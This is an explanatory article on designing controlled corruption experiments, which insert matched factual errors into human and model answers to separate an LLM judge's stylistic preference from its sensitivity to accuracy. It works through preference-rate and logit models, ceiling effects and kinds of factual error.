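# Controlled corruption experiments for separating stylistic preference from factual accuracy in LLM judging

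## LLM judges and the confounding of style with accuracy

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores an answer to a question or chooses the better of two answers. Developers use LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and many public rankings of language models now depend on them. If a judge compares answers written by a person and a model and keeps choosing the model's, those answers may be more accurate, or the judge may simply prefer their style. Researchers can try to distinguish these explanations with a controlled corruption experiment, in which they insert a factual error into one answer, the other or both, and measure how much the judge's choices change.

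### How a judge arrives at a preference rate

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic formats. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a numerical score. The experimenter can also supply a reference solution, which can greatly improve the judge's accuracy. When GPT-4 graded answers to ten maths questions, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution.

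Pairwise comparison suits corruption experiments better than grading each answer separately, because separate grades often tie, and ties could easily hide the effect of one wrong date. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a GPT-5 judge scoring from 0 to 100 gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs, but almost always named a winner when the prompt put the two answers side by side.

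A pairwise verdict need not be all or nothing. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, describe an open-source library whose default prompt asks the judge for two scores between 0 and 10, one per answer. The library then converts the scores into a probability that answer B is the better one:

$$P(B \text{ better}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.3\,(s_B - s_A)}}$$

Equal scores give 0.5, a two-point lead gives about 0.65, and the largest possible lead gives about 0.95.

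The preference rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge chooses a given side, here the model answer. If the model answer wins W times and ties T times in N comparisons, a common convention, which *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) follows, counts a tie as half a win:

$$\text{preference rate} = \frac{W + T/2}{N}$$

Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs, each in both orders, and the model answer wins 260 of the 400 verdicts and ties 40. Counting each tie as half a win, the preference rate is 70%. Running both orders guards against position bias, the tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears in the prompt.

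Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs or those of related models more than their quality warrants, is harder to cancel out. Zheng and colleagues looked for it by comparing the win rates given by LLM judges with those given by humans. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers concluded that they had too little data to call the effect a bias.

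Human votes do not establish which answer is right either. Lushtaku and colleagues measured agreement between judges and human voters using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their tuned general-purpose judges scored between 0.11 and 0.17. The researchers re-annotated 200 instructions by hand and reached only 0.2 themselves. People often disagree about which of two decent answers is better, and their votes do not record their reasons.

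### Style, factual accuracy and faithfulness

Style covers the properties of an answer that can change while its claims stay the same: wording, tone, formatting and some differences in length. Factual accuracy is how well the claims match the world, while faithfulness is how well they match a supplied source, whether or not that source is true.

Suppose a student asks what happened in *Hyde v Wrench*, an English contract case of 1840, and the supplied source is a short casebook note that gives only the two prices and the ruling.

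| Version | Answer | Accurate? | Faithful to the note? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Wrench offered his farm for £1,000. Hyde countered with £950, and the court held that this ended the original offer. | Yes | Yes |
| New style, same facts | So Wrench wants £1,000 for the farm, Hyde comes back with £950, and that's it: the court held that the first offer was dead. | Yes | Yes |
| Same style, false fact | Wrench offered his farm for £1,000. Hyde countered with £950, and the court held that this preserved the original offer. | No | No |
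| True, but absent from the source | Wrench offered his farm for £1,000. Hyde countered with £950, and Lord Langdale held that this ended the original offer. | Yes | No |

The last version doesn't mislead readers, since Lord Langdale did decide the case, but an LLM judge told to accept only what the note supports should still mark it down. Conversely, if the note misprinted £950 as £590, an answer that copied the misprint would be faithful to the note but factually wrong.

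Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, call additions like the Lord Langdale one factual hallucinations: information that is correct but not in the source document. These matter for comparisons with human writing because people often add such information too. The journalists who wrote the reference summaries in that study often included true background that the article lacked. A judge that checks faithfulness to the source could penalise a knowledgeable human for adding correct information, and an experimenter could then mistake that penalty for evidence of inaccuracy.

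### Why a high preference rate for model answers is ambiguous

A model's answer and a human's answer to the same question differ in length, structure, tone, completeness and correctness, but the judge gives a single verdict covering them all.

There is decent evidence that style alone can change a judge's verdict. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and pasted the rephrased list in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 only 8.7%. Those judges are old, and newer ones vary in the style they prefer. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the judges favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards concise ones. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) tested four general-purpose judges on research ideas under controlled changes of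 style. The changes most affected ratings of clarity, as one might expect, and of feasibility, which should not depend on phrasing.

But style does not explain every error judges make on human work. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) examined how judges grade mathematics solutions by real students, which tend to be less polished than a model's. The researchers took 72 solutions that the judge had seriously misgraded and rewrote them in a standard format while keeping their logic. The judge still seriously misgraded 88.9% of them, apparently because it had trouble following the students' reasoning. That difficulty could lower the scores of human answers even when the judge has no stylistic preference and the answers are no less accurate.

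A judge may also miss errors in model answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal and compared GPT-4o's marks with those of the human examiners. The marks roughly agreed on style and language, but GPT-4o graded substance more generously and largely overlooked legal and logical weaknesses that the examiners had listed. So a high preference rate for model answers does not show whether they are more accurate, less accurate or about the same.

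### The law professors' comparisons

The best recent example of the problem involves human judges. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, recruited sixteen contracts professors from fourteen US law schools who all taught from the same casebook. The professors wrote questions that students might bring to office hours, and the researchers chose forty. Each professor then answered ten questions written by colleagues, spending about three minutes on each and avoiding research where possible. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM with the casebook loaded as its source, answered all forty.

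The professors next made 2,918 comparisons between pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them. They never judged their own answers and could not declare a tie. Some pairs had one answer from each of the two systems. In the pairs with one human and one model answer, the professors chose the model's 75.33% of the time (75.92% for Gemini and 74.75% for NotebookLM). Every professor chose the model answers at least 56% of the time, and the most successful human writer won 51.15% of comparisons with the models.

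Professors were asked to choose the answer they would rather give to a student, considering "clarity, doctrinal accuracy, and pedagogical usefulness" and then going by overall judgment. Each vote therefore combined style and accuracy, and nobody marked the answers separately for correctness. Salinas and colleagues also let the professors flag answers likely to harm a student's learning. On average, the professors flagged 12.06% of human answers and 3.53% of model answers. This is some evidence that the human answers, which were written in a hurry, contained more real mistakes. It is weaker evidence than an error count, because the professors had just read the same prose and could have mistaken a curt answer for a bad one.

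### The limits of regression on surface features

Salinas and colleagues knew that style could be doing the work and tried to adjust for it. They measured seven features of each answer from its words and syntax, without regard to meaning. These included length, structural organisation, confidence of tone and the Flesch reading-ease score, which depends on sentence length and syllable counts. They then fitted a logistic regression to the differences between the two answers in each pair:

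$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ chosen})}{1 - P(A \text{ chosen})} = \sum_k \beta_k \,(x_{A,k} - x_{B,k})$$

Here $x_{A,k}$ is the value of feature $k$ in answer A, and $\beta_k$ is its weight in the regression. Length had the largest weight, 0.634 on a standardised logarithmic scale, so a lead of one standard deviation nearly doubled the odds of winning. Readability and pedagogical support (questions to the student and similar scaffolding) had negative weights, and the other four features had weights close to zero. Length mattered most even though the researchers had told the models to keep to 50–108 words, a range taken from the professors' sample answers.

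The researchers then estimated how often the models would have won if only these features mattered. The models consistently won more often than predicted, and the gap was widest where the features favored them least. Salinas and colleagues conclude that content plausibly drives at least part of the advantage, but their warning that none of the estimates is causal without strong assumptions deserves more weight.

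The residual, the part of the advantage that the features fail to predict, can include style as well as content. The seven crude measures leave out most of what people mean by good writing, such as the order in which an explanation unfolds or whether it sounds finished. The researchers standardised typography and formatting but left words of encouragement in place, since both human and model answers had them. If professors like smooth paragraphs and no feature captures smoothness, that preference becomes part of the residual and can be mistaken for a preference for content.

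The opposite error is just as easy to make, because a longer answer may contain more content. One of the forty questions is when an offer is irrevocable. An answer that mentions only option contracts is shorter than one that also covers firm offers by merchants because it leaves out relevant law. A regression attributes the longer answer's win to length, though the professor may have preferred it for its completeness.

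A simplified linear version shows both errors together. Let a judge's liking for an answer be $aM + bU + cC$, where M is measured style, U is unmeasured style and C is content. A regression on M alone estimates

$$a + b\,\delta_U + c\,\delta_C$$

where $\delta_U$ and $\delta_C$ are the amounts by which U and C tend to rise with each unit of M. Some of the effect of content leaks into the weight on style, while whatever part of U does not move with M stays in the residual alongside content. The size of the residual is therefore neither a floor nor a ceiling for the effect of content. More comparisons of the same kind would shrink the error bars and leave this problem where it was.

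The estimated effect of length on preference can depend heavily on what else the analysis controls for. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 preferences from clinicians who compared pairs of model answers to their own medical questions. Preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804. Once the analysis gave each model its own quality rating and added other style features, the coefficient on length fell to nearly zero. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that length contributes little to perceived quality. The ratings could also have absorbed the effect of length, since any preference for longer answers would raise the rating of a model that consistently writes them. Among the 153 votes that came with a reason, the most common reason was depth and detail, which is hard to provide in fewer words.

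Salinas and colleagues also argue that the professors were judging substance because they agreed with one another. Mean agreement ranged from about 65% on hypotheticals and doctrinal recall to about 77% on policy questions. But two professors who each picked the model answer at random 75% of the time would agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), and agreement on most question types was only slightly higher than that. Any standard the professors did share might also partly be a shared taste in prose.

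### From human judges to an LLM judge

Salinas and colleagues wanted to rank more systems than sixteen professors had time to evaluate. Once the professors had voted, the team tested whether an LLM, Meta's Llama-4 Maverick, could judge in their place. They removed one professor's votes at a time, took the majority vote of the remaining professors on each answer pair, and checked how often the removed professor and Maverick each matched that majority. Across 754 distinct pairs, Maverick matched it about as often as the best-aligned professor did. Maverick then judged 42,652 more pairs, and every model tested ranked above the human instructors on average.

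This validation supports using Maverick as a substitute for the professors' preferences, but it cannot show that Maverick responds to accuracy. If the professors voted partly for style, a judge that matched their votes more closely would also reproduce their mix of style and accuracy more closely. The votes were so lopsided that always choosing the model answer would probably also agree with the majority on most of the human-versus-model pairs. Maverick was instructed to ignore stylistic cues that might reveal who or what had written an answer, but that does not show that it did.

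In all these comparisons, the answers differ in ways that no experimenter controlled. Rewriting the human answer in the model's style could show whether the preference disappears, but Zheng and colleagues had already noted that it is hard to restyle an answer without changing its quality. Changing a fact is a smaller edit. Experimenters can reverse one holding in a professor's answer and leave the length, tone and order of explanation unchanged. They can do the same to the model's answer, or to both. If the judge then chooses the altered answer less often than the original, by more than chance would allow, the false holding is the reason, because nothing else changed.

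## Corrupting the human answer, the model answer or both

Suppose a professor and a model have both answered the question about *Hyde v Wrench*, and both correctly write that Hyde's counter-offer ended the original offer. An experimenter can create four conditions by changing "ended" to "preserved" in the professor's answer, the model's, both or neither. The same judge then compares the two answers in each condition. The table shows how often three imaginary judges would choose the model's answer, assuming that judges that respond to style would choose it 70% of the time based on style alone.

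| Condition | Human answer | Model answer | Judge that reads only style | Judge that reads only accuracy | Mixed judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pair | ended | ended | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Human answer corrupted | preserved | ended | 70% | 100% | Above 70% |
| Model answer corrupted | ended | preserved | 70% | 0% | Below 70% |
| Both corrupted | preserved | preserved | 70% | 50% | About 70% |

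The style-only judge has the same preference rate in every condition because the corruption doesn't change style. The accuracy-only judge always picks the true answer over the false one, and ties or guesses when both are equally accurate. Its 50% rate on the clean pair therefore depends on the original answers having no errors, or equally serious ones. Real judges presumably respond to both style and accuracy, so the important measurement is how far corruption shifts their preference rates.

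### A simple model of the preference rate

The formula below is an illustration of how style and errors might combine, and no one has established that judges follow it:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{model preferred}) = \ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a + b\,(e_H - e_M)$$

Here $e_H$ and $e_M$ count the errors inserted into the human and model answers, $a$ is the model answer's advantage in the clean pair, and $b$ is the weight of one error. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. A preference rate of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33, and the logarithm of 2.33 is 0.847. Three judges with that same clean advantage can respond to errors quite differently:

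| Weight of one error | Clean pair | Human answer corrupted | Model answer corrupted | Both corrupted | a/b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1.5 | 70% | 91% | 34% | 70% | 0.56 |
| b = 0.4 | 70% | 78% | 61% | 70% | 2.1 |
| b = 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | None |

With b = 1.5, an error in the human answer multiplies the model's odds by about 4.5, which raises the odds from 2.33 to 10.5 and the preference rate to 91%. An error in the model answer divides the odds by the same factor and lowers the rate to 34%.

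The ratio a/b is the number of errors in the model answer that would cancel its clean advantage. It need not be a whole number, so it is best read as an exchange rate between errors and that advantage. For the judge with b = 1.5, the ratio is 0.56, so a single error is more than enough to make the human answer the favourite. The judge with b = 0.4 still chooses the model answer 61% of the time after one error and 51% after two, but only 41% after three. If b is zero, no number of errors cancels the advantage.

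Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) modelled judges this way in *JudgeProfile*, fitting the choices of 21 LLM judges with a logistic model that has an intercept and a weight for each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and correctness. The fitted models predicted about 82% of the judges' choices. Cao and colleagues warn that the weights describe a judge's behaviour and not its internal computation, which is also true of b.

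The inputs to their model are the judges' own reports of which answer had more of each attribute. This is especially risky for accuracy, because when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. In a corruption experiment, the experimenter already knows which answer contains the inserted error.

The formula treats every error as equally serious, which is false once an answer contains several. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) built graded corruptions in *Can We Trust the Judges?* by altering more of a correct answer's facts at each of four levels. In their example about American independence, the mildest version moves the adoption of the Declaration from 4 July to 5 August 1776. The most extreme version also says the colonies escaped Spanish rule. A judge could reasonably penalize the second error far more than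 the first. Graded corruptions let an experimenter check whether the judge penalizes each further error about as much as the last, but for estimating b it is simpler to insert one error per answer and keep the errors similarly serious.

### Unequal percentages and ceiling effects

For the judge with b = 1.5, corrupting the human answer raises the preference rate by 21 percentage points, while corrupting the model answer lowers it by 36. Both errors have the same weight in the formula, so the difference does not mean that the judge is stricter with the model. The changes differ because a percentage has less room to rise as it approaches 100.

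Psychologists have been making this mistake for decades, according to Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*. Their simplest example is a 100 km drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The two increases are equal in kilometres per hour but not in minutes saved. They call an interaction removable if a change of scale can make it disappear.

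The opposite mistake is to miss a real difference because the percentage-point changes are equal. Suppose a judge prefers the model answer 70% of the time when both answers are clean, 90% when the human answer is corrupted and 50% when the model answer is corrupted. Both changes are 20 points. On the logit scale, though, corrupting the human answer shifted the judge's preference by 1.35 and corrupting the model answer shifted it by only 0.85, so this judge may well be more lenient with the model.

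The logit scale is not the single correct scale either. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a psychology paper on why repeated statements seem truer, discusses the probit as another way to turn bounded percentages into an unbounded scale. The two effects for b = 1.5 are equal in logits but are 0.83 and 0.93 in probits. An experimenter who finds a small asymmetry on one scale should check that it also appears on the other before trying to explain it.

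Some interactions remain under any rescaling that preserves the order of the rates. If an error in the human answer made the judge prefer the model answer more often when the model answer was clean but less often when it was corrupted, no such rescaling could make the two effects agree. Wagenmakers and colleagues call these crossover interactions nonremovable.

An error changes the preference rate much less when the judge already prefers the model answer almost every time. At a clean rate of 98%, an error with b = 1.5 in the human answer can raise the rate only to 99.5%. Few experiments could detect a gain that small, and someone who ran only this condition might report that the judge ignores errors. Corrupting the model answer instead lowers the rate to 92%. That drop is easier to detect but still looks small, even though the same error would lower a clean rate of 70% by 36 points.

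Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) also ran into a ceiling in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, using a different design. They had GPT-4o write both a correct answer and a counterpart with a planted error for each of 2,092 questions. Most of the seven judges they tested scored above 90% on most measures, so the scores did little to distinguish them. On 245 harder items, the judges' scores for catching fabricated facts differed by as much as 79.9 points. The researchers had chosen those items because at least one judge got them wrong, which made the test somewhat circular. They therefore also had Gemini 2.5 Pro build 139 hard pairs without reference to the judges' errors.

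In an experiment with human and model answers, the experimenter can look for questions on which the clean preference rate is closer to 50%. It is best to choose these questions using one set of verdicts and measure their clean rates again using another. Some pairs will be near 50% by chance, and their rates would move away from it on a second run even without any corruption.

Averaging over very different pairs can make the estimated error weights too low, and can make them differ between the human and model answers even when the judge treats both identically. If half the pairs have a clean rate of 95% and the other half 45%, the average is 70%. If every error has a weight of 1.5, the average rises to 89% when the human answer is corrupted and falls to 48% when the model answer is corrupted. Fitting the formula to these averages gives a weight of about 1.2 for errors in the human answer and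 0.9 for errors in the model answer. Giving each pair its own value of a fixes this, because the analysis then compares each corrupted pair with its own clean version. This requires repeated verdicts or some assumption about how a varies, because a single verdict per pair gives very little information about that pair's clean rate.

### What one-sided corruption misses

Many experiments on judges edit only one of the two answers. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested for several biases by having a judge compare two answers, then altering one and asking again. For example, they padded an answer or gave it a fake citation. They meant these edits to leave the answer's correctness unchanged, so they counted any change of verdict against the judge. This is a sensible way to test whether a judge responds to something it should ignore.

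Corrupting only the human answer works less well for factual errors. It doesn't show whether the judge would prefer a false model answer to a true human one, which is the failure that users of LLM judges have most reason to fear. It can also completely hide the effect of the errors if the judge already prefers the model answer almost every time, because that preference has little room to rise.

Corrupting only the model answer addresses both problems, and it is probably the best choice for someone who can run only one corrupted condition. But if the preference rate falls from 70% to 61%, the experimenter can't tell whether the judge is lenient towards errors in general or towards errors in model prose. To find out, the experimenter would also have to corrupt the human answer in the same way.

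An experiment that only corrupted both answers would be nearly useless for measuring b. In the worked example, all three judges choose the model answer 70% of the time in that condition, including the judge that ignores errors.

The both-corrupted condition becomes useful alongside the others. The simple formula has two unknowns, a and b, and four conditions give four preference rates, which leaves two checks on whether the formula fits. The rate with both answers corrupted should match the clean rate, and the two one-sided corruptions should move the logit equally far in opposite directions. If either check fails, a fuller version can describe what happened:

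$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{model preferred}) = a + b_H e_H - b_M e_M + c\,e_H e_M$$

Errors in the human and model answers now have separate weights, and $c$ captures any effect that appears only when both answers contain an error. A positive $c$ might mean that the judge relies on style instead of accuracy when both answers are flawed. With at most one error per answer, this version has as many unknowns as conditions. It will therefore fit any four rates perfectly, so a good fit is not evidence that it is right.

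Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, had GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 rewrite human-written passages that each answered a factual question. They then put either the true answer or a false one into each version, covering all four combinations. A model had to answer the question using a human passage and its own rewrite, and the researchers recorded which of the two it drew on rather than asking it to judge their quality.

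On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 drew on its own passage 71% of the time when only the human passage was false and 30% of the time when only its own was. These rates are almost symmetrical around 50%, so the simple formula would give an *a* near zero and predict a rate of about 50% when both passages were false, but the actual rate was 64%. LLaMA-2 showed the same pattern on these questions, with rates of 81%, 19% and 65% in the same three conditions. On a second set, when both passages were false, GPT-3.5 drew on its own 58% of the time and LLaMA-2 just under 50%.

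Chen and colleagues conclude that models tend to favor their own false information over other people's. That could be right, and it would correspond to a positive $c$. But they identified the chosen passage differently across conditions. When the two passages gave different answers, they inferred the source from the model's reply. When the answers matched, they asked the model which passage it had used, and its report may have been unreliable. This change in method could explain part of the gap between 50% and 64%.

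### Unequal errors or unequal penalties

If corrupting the human answer moves the logit further than corrupting the model answer, the judge may be more forgiving of errors written in the model's style. But the difference could also arise because the error in the human answer was more serious. A request for "one factual error" in each answer might produce a reversed holding in the human answer and a misdated case in the model answer.

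Who writes the errors also matters. Gharsallah and colleagues note that BUMP, an earlier collection of 889 corrupted summaries, used only human-written edits because errors made by models were systematically different from those made by people. If a person corrupts the human answers and a model corrupts the model answers, any difference between their errors will look like a difference in how the judge treats the two styles.

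The best way to keep the errors equal is to replace the same true claim with the same false one in both answers. In the *Hyde v Wrench* pair, both answers say that the counter-offer ended the original offer, so both can be changed to say that the original offer survived. If the judge then penalizes one answer more than the other, the difference must come from how it treats the claim in its surroundings, because the claim is equally false in both. Writing errors that fit the surrounding text without changing its style is a separate problem, as is finding a control edit to show that the judge is responding to the falsehood and not to signs of editing.

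Chen and colleagues' data include a small example of an unequal penalty. In a separate test, they asked GPT-3.5 to rate single passages from 1 to 5, considering both writing style and factuality. Their published score counts give these averages (the costs come from the unrounded figures):

| Questions and passage | True answer | False answer | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, human passage | 4.00 | 3.91 | 0.09 |
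| First set, GPT-3.5's rewrite | 4.13 | 4.09 | 0.04 |
| Second set, human passage | 3.93 | 3.82 | 0.12 |
| Second set, GPT-3.5's rewrite | 4.06 | 3.99 | 0.07 |

False answers lowered GPT-3.5's scores for its own rewrites about half as much as its scores for the human passages, and the false rewrites still scored higher than the true human passages. But the differences are tiny, and GPT-3.5 gave the great majority of passages a 4. With scores this close together, the drops may look unequal only because the rewrites started higher on the scale. GPT-3.5 is also a very old model, so the example is more useful for its design than as evidence about current judges.

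The same false claim can do more damage to one answer than to the other. A holding might be the whole point of a 50-word human answer but only one of six points in a 100-word model answer. Falsifying it then ruins a larger part of the human answer, so a judge that ignores style could reasonably penalise the human answer more. Experimenters can reduce this problem by choosing claims that are equally central to both answers, or they can at least record how much of each answer depends on the claim.

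A matched design can corrupt only claims that appear in both answers. If the model answer is longer, some of its claims will have no counterpart in the human one, so the design leaves them intact. The model's real errors could be most likely to go unnoticed in those extra claims. A judge that catches errors in the shared claims may still miss them in the rest.

Matched errors also change what comparing the answers can reveal. If only one answer says that the offer survived, the judge can use the contradiction to locate the error. If both say so, they appear to confirm each other, and a judge that doesn't know the case may miss the error. The preference rate can return to its clean value because the judge detected both errors and treated them equally, or because it detected neither. The rate alone doesn't show which happened, just as a low b doesn't show whether a judge misses errors or detects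 them but gives them little weight.

### What the clean advantage still contains

Corruption can identify b but not a. The clean advantage still mixes style with real differences in quality, and either could fully explain the judge's 70% clean rate, even if b is large.

The same ambiguity affects research on self-preference, since a judge's own answer may be the better one. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that style and quality are inevitably mixed in generated text, so they had judges score selections instead. When the judges did not know who had made a selection, they showed no preference for their own, and they scored their own slightly lower once the researchers controlled for selection quality and judge severity. This suggests that some apparent self-preference in ordinary comparisons comes from the text itself,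 although scoring selections differs greatly from judging a legal explanation.

Another approach is to look for answers of equal quality. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 0 to 10 and paired those whose average scores were no more than 0.25 apart. On deliberately difficult cases, this method matched human experts' judgments of whether two answers were equally good 79.8% of the time. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) similarly uses the combined verdicts of several strong LLMs as a stand-in for an answer's true quality.

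If the scoring models used in these methods share the judge's preference for polished prose, a plain human answer would need better content to earn the same score as a model answer. The methods would then treat the two answers as equal in quality even though the human answer was better. A judge that chose each answer half the time would appear to have no preference for the model's style, and the estimate of *a* would be too low.

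An experiment can also measure a particular style preference directly. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) presents a judge with the same correct answer twice, once plain and once with a Markdown bullet in front, and asks which version is more faithful. Content cannot explain a preference between them. But the test always shows the two versions in the same order, so a preference for one position could be mistaken for a preference for bullets. Bullets are also a very small part of what makes model prose recognisable, so even a perfect version of this test would explain little of any preference a judge has for that prose.

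When the judge also wrote the model answer, the clean advantage may include self-preference. Corrupting that answer does not show whether it does, because a judge that still chooses its own false answer could be favouring itself or could be unsure which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate these explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model. If the judge is just as willing to choose the substitute, its own authorship was not the reason. When they applied this comparison to earlier experiments, only about half of the results remained statistically significant. A corruption experiment can make a similar comparison by putting the same false claim into an answer from a different model.

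### Errors already in the clean answers

A "clean" answer, meaning one the experimenter has not corrupted, may well contain mistakes. Careful editing does not remove them all. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) draws its examples from published corrections to text that people had already proofread. The law professors in Salinas and colleagues' study wrote in a hurry, so some of their original answers probably contained errors.

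If the human answer already wrongly says that Hyde's counter-offer preserved the original offer, there is no true claim to reverse, and an automated edit might correct the error by accident. The experimenter would record one inserted error when the number of errors had stayed the same or fallen. The estimate of b would then be too small.

Existing errors can also account for some or all of a. If h and m are the numbers of errors that the human and model answers contained from the start, and the judge weighs them like inserted ones, the clean advantage splits into two parts:

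$$a = b\,(h - m) + r$$

where $r$ is what remains for style, completeness and everything else. Suppose b is 1.5 and fact-checkers find that the human answers contain, on average, 0.3 more errors than the model answers. Those errors account for 0.45 of the 0.847 advantage. Without them the model's preference rate would be roughly 60% instead of 70%, although this treats every pair as if it had the average number of errors.

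The ratio a/b is also the number of extra errors per human answer that would explain the whole clean advantage. For a judge with b = 1.5, that number is 0.56, which is plausible for legal explanations written in three minutes. For a judge with b = 0.4, it is 2.1. That many extra errors in an answer of about 100 words would be hard for a fact-checker to miss, so most of the advantage for that judge would have to come from something other than factual errors like the inserted ones.

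The calculation assumes that the judge treats natural and inserted errors alike. A professor's slip may be subtler than a reversed holding, or it may come in a sentence so hesitant that the judge would mark it down anyway. But checking the clean answers takes fairly little extra work, since the experimenter already has to find their factual claims in order to corrupt them. The fact-checkers should not know which answers came from people, and they should check every claim in both answers, including those that won't be corrupted.

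## Inserting a factual error without changing the style

A corruption experiment needs an edit that makes one claim false and leaves the style unchanged. Some errors can't meet that requirement because they change the answer's length. A language model asked to insert an error may also rewrite the surrounding sentences.

### Kinds of factual error

Researchers have classified factual errors in many overlapping ways. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) lists sixteen names from earlier work, some of which mean much the same thing, such as "number error" and "quantity error". Seven kinds cover most of what an experimenter would want to insert. The table applies each to the sentence "In 1840 a court held that Hyde's counter-offer of £950 had ended Wrench's offer to sell his farm."

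| Kind of error | Corrupted sentence | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | In 1840 a court held that Hyde's counter-offer of £950 had ended Wrench's offer to sell his mill. | 18 |
| Wrong number | In 1840 a court held that Hyde's counter-offer of £590 had ended Wrench's offer to sell his farm. | 18 |
| Wrong date | In 1804 a court held that Hyde's counter-offer of £950 had ended Wrench's offer to sell his farm. | 18 |
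| Wrong relation | In 1840 a court held that Wrench's counter-offer of £950 had ended Hyde's offer to sell his farm. | 18 |
| Negation | In 1840 a court held that Hyde's counter-offer of £950 had not ended Wrench's offer to sell his farm. | 19 |
| Unsupported addition | In 1840 a court held that Hyde's counter-offer of £950 had ended Wrench's offer to sell his farm, which he had inherited from an uncle. | 25 |
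| Omission | In 1840 a court held that Hyde's counter-offer had ended Wrench's offer to sell his farm. | 16 |

*Reference Matters* (2023) also classifies errors by whether the edit adds, deletes or modifies words. This distinction matters more than the subject of the error for separating style from accuracy. A judge that favours long answers might reward an invented detail for its length while penalising it for being false, and the two effects could cancel out. An omission makes the answer shorter and less complete, so the judge may mark it down without detecting any error.

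Additions and omissions can also leave every claim true. The last sentence in the table is still correct, and Wrench may have had a generous uncle. Unsupported additions therefore suit tests of faithfulness, such as the benchmark *Face4RAG* (2024), better than tests of accuracy. Some omissions make an answer wrong. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a database command that deletes inactive users, but deletes every user if its final condition is left out.

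Replacing a word or swapping two roles is usually safest, but some replacements also change the tone. In one example from *InFi-Check* (2026), a forecast that film takings for 2023 "should still reach" $9 billion becomes a statement that they "reached" it. The edit makes the sentence false but also removes the hedge, so a judge biased toward confident prose might prefer it.

### Making the edit step by step

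1. List the factual claims in both answers and mark the ones they share. Gharsallah and colleagues automated part of this. Their program picks out names, quantities and other factual details from an answer and discards any that already appear in the question. A language model then ranks the rest by importance.

2. Choose a shared claim that matters to the question. In Gharsallah and colleagues' example, the question is who the United States won its independence from. The first three levels of corruption change dates and details of the holiday but leave "British rule" in place. A judge could fairly give those versions a good mark, since they still answer the question correctly.

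3. Make the smallest edit that falsifies the claim. Don-Yehiya and colleagues told Gemini 3 Flash, the model that wrote their corruptions, to make minimal changes and keep a log explaining them.

4. Keep the length, hedging and formatting. One prompt in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), written to make scientific sentences overclaim, allows exactly one edit and requires the same register and a similar length.

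5. Check that no other sentence contradicts the new claim. Gharsallah and colleagues' mildest corruption, with its 5 August date, still calls the holiday the Fourth of July. It also says that Congress had voted "two days earlier, on July 2". A judge could spot the problem without knowing any American history, so the edit would partly test whether the judge notices incoherence.

6. Have someone other than the editor confirm from a reliable source that the original claim is true and the new one is false.

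An edit can change the text without making it false, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues had annotators check 96 corrupted answers by hand. Of the 64 answers to difficult questions on subjects such as software and mathematics, 92.2% were wrong. Of the 32 pieces of creative writing, only 59.4% were wrong, presumably because stories contain fewer factual claims. The researchers left creative writing out of their main results.

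Failed edits make a judge look more lenient than it is. For the judge with b = 1.5, corrupting the model answers should lower the preference rate from 70% to 34%. If only 59.4% of the edits work, the rate falls only to about 49%, and the formula gives a b of 0.9. If 92.2% work, the estimate is about 1.4.

A check that corruptions look reasonable overall can miss edits that leave the core fact intact. Gharsallah and colleagues had two evaluators compare their program's corruptions with an expert's, without saying which was which. Of the 80 comparisons, 82.5% were ties, and the researchers concluded that the program did no worse than the expert. But the evaluators were judging how well each answer matched an intended degree of error, and they had no instructions for edits that missed the main point. In an answer about who breaks ties in the US Senate, for example, the program changed other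 details but left the core fact alone.

Dobrowolska, Hintzen and colleagues (2026) were more careful in *Tiny Moves*, where they planted errors in descriptions of biological pathways to see whether AI agents could repair them. A language model wrote the errors, and two domain experts reviewed and corrected them by hand.

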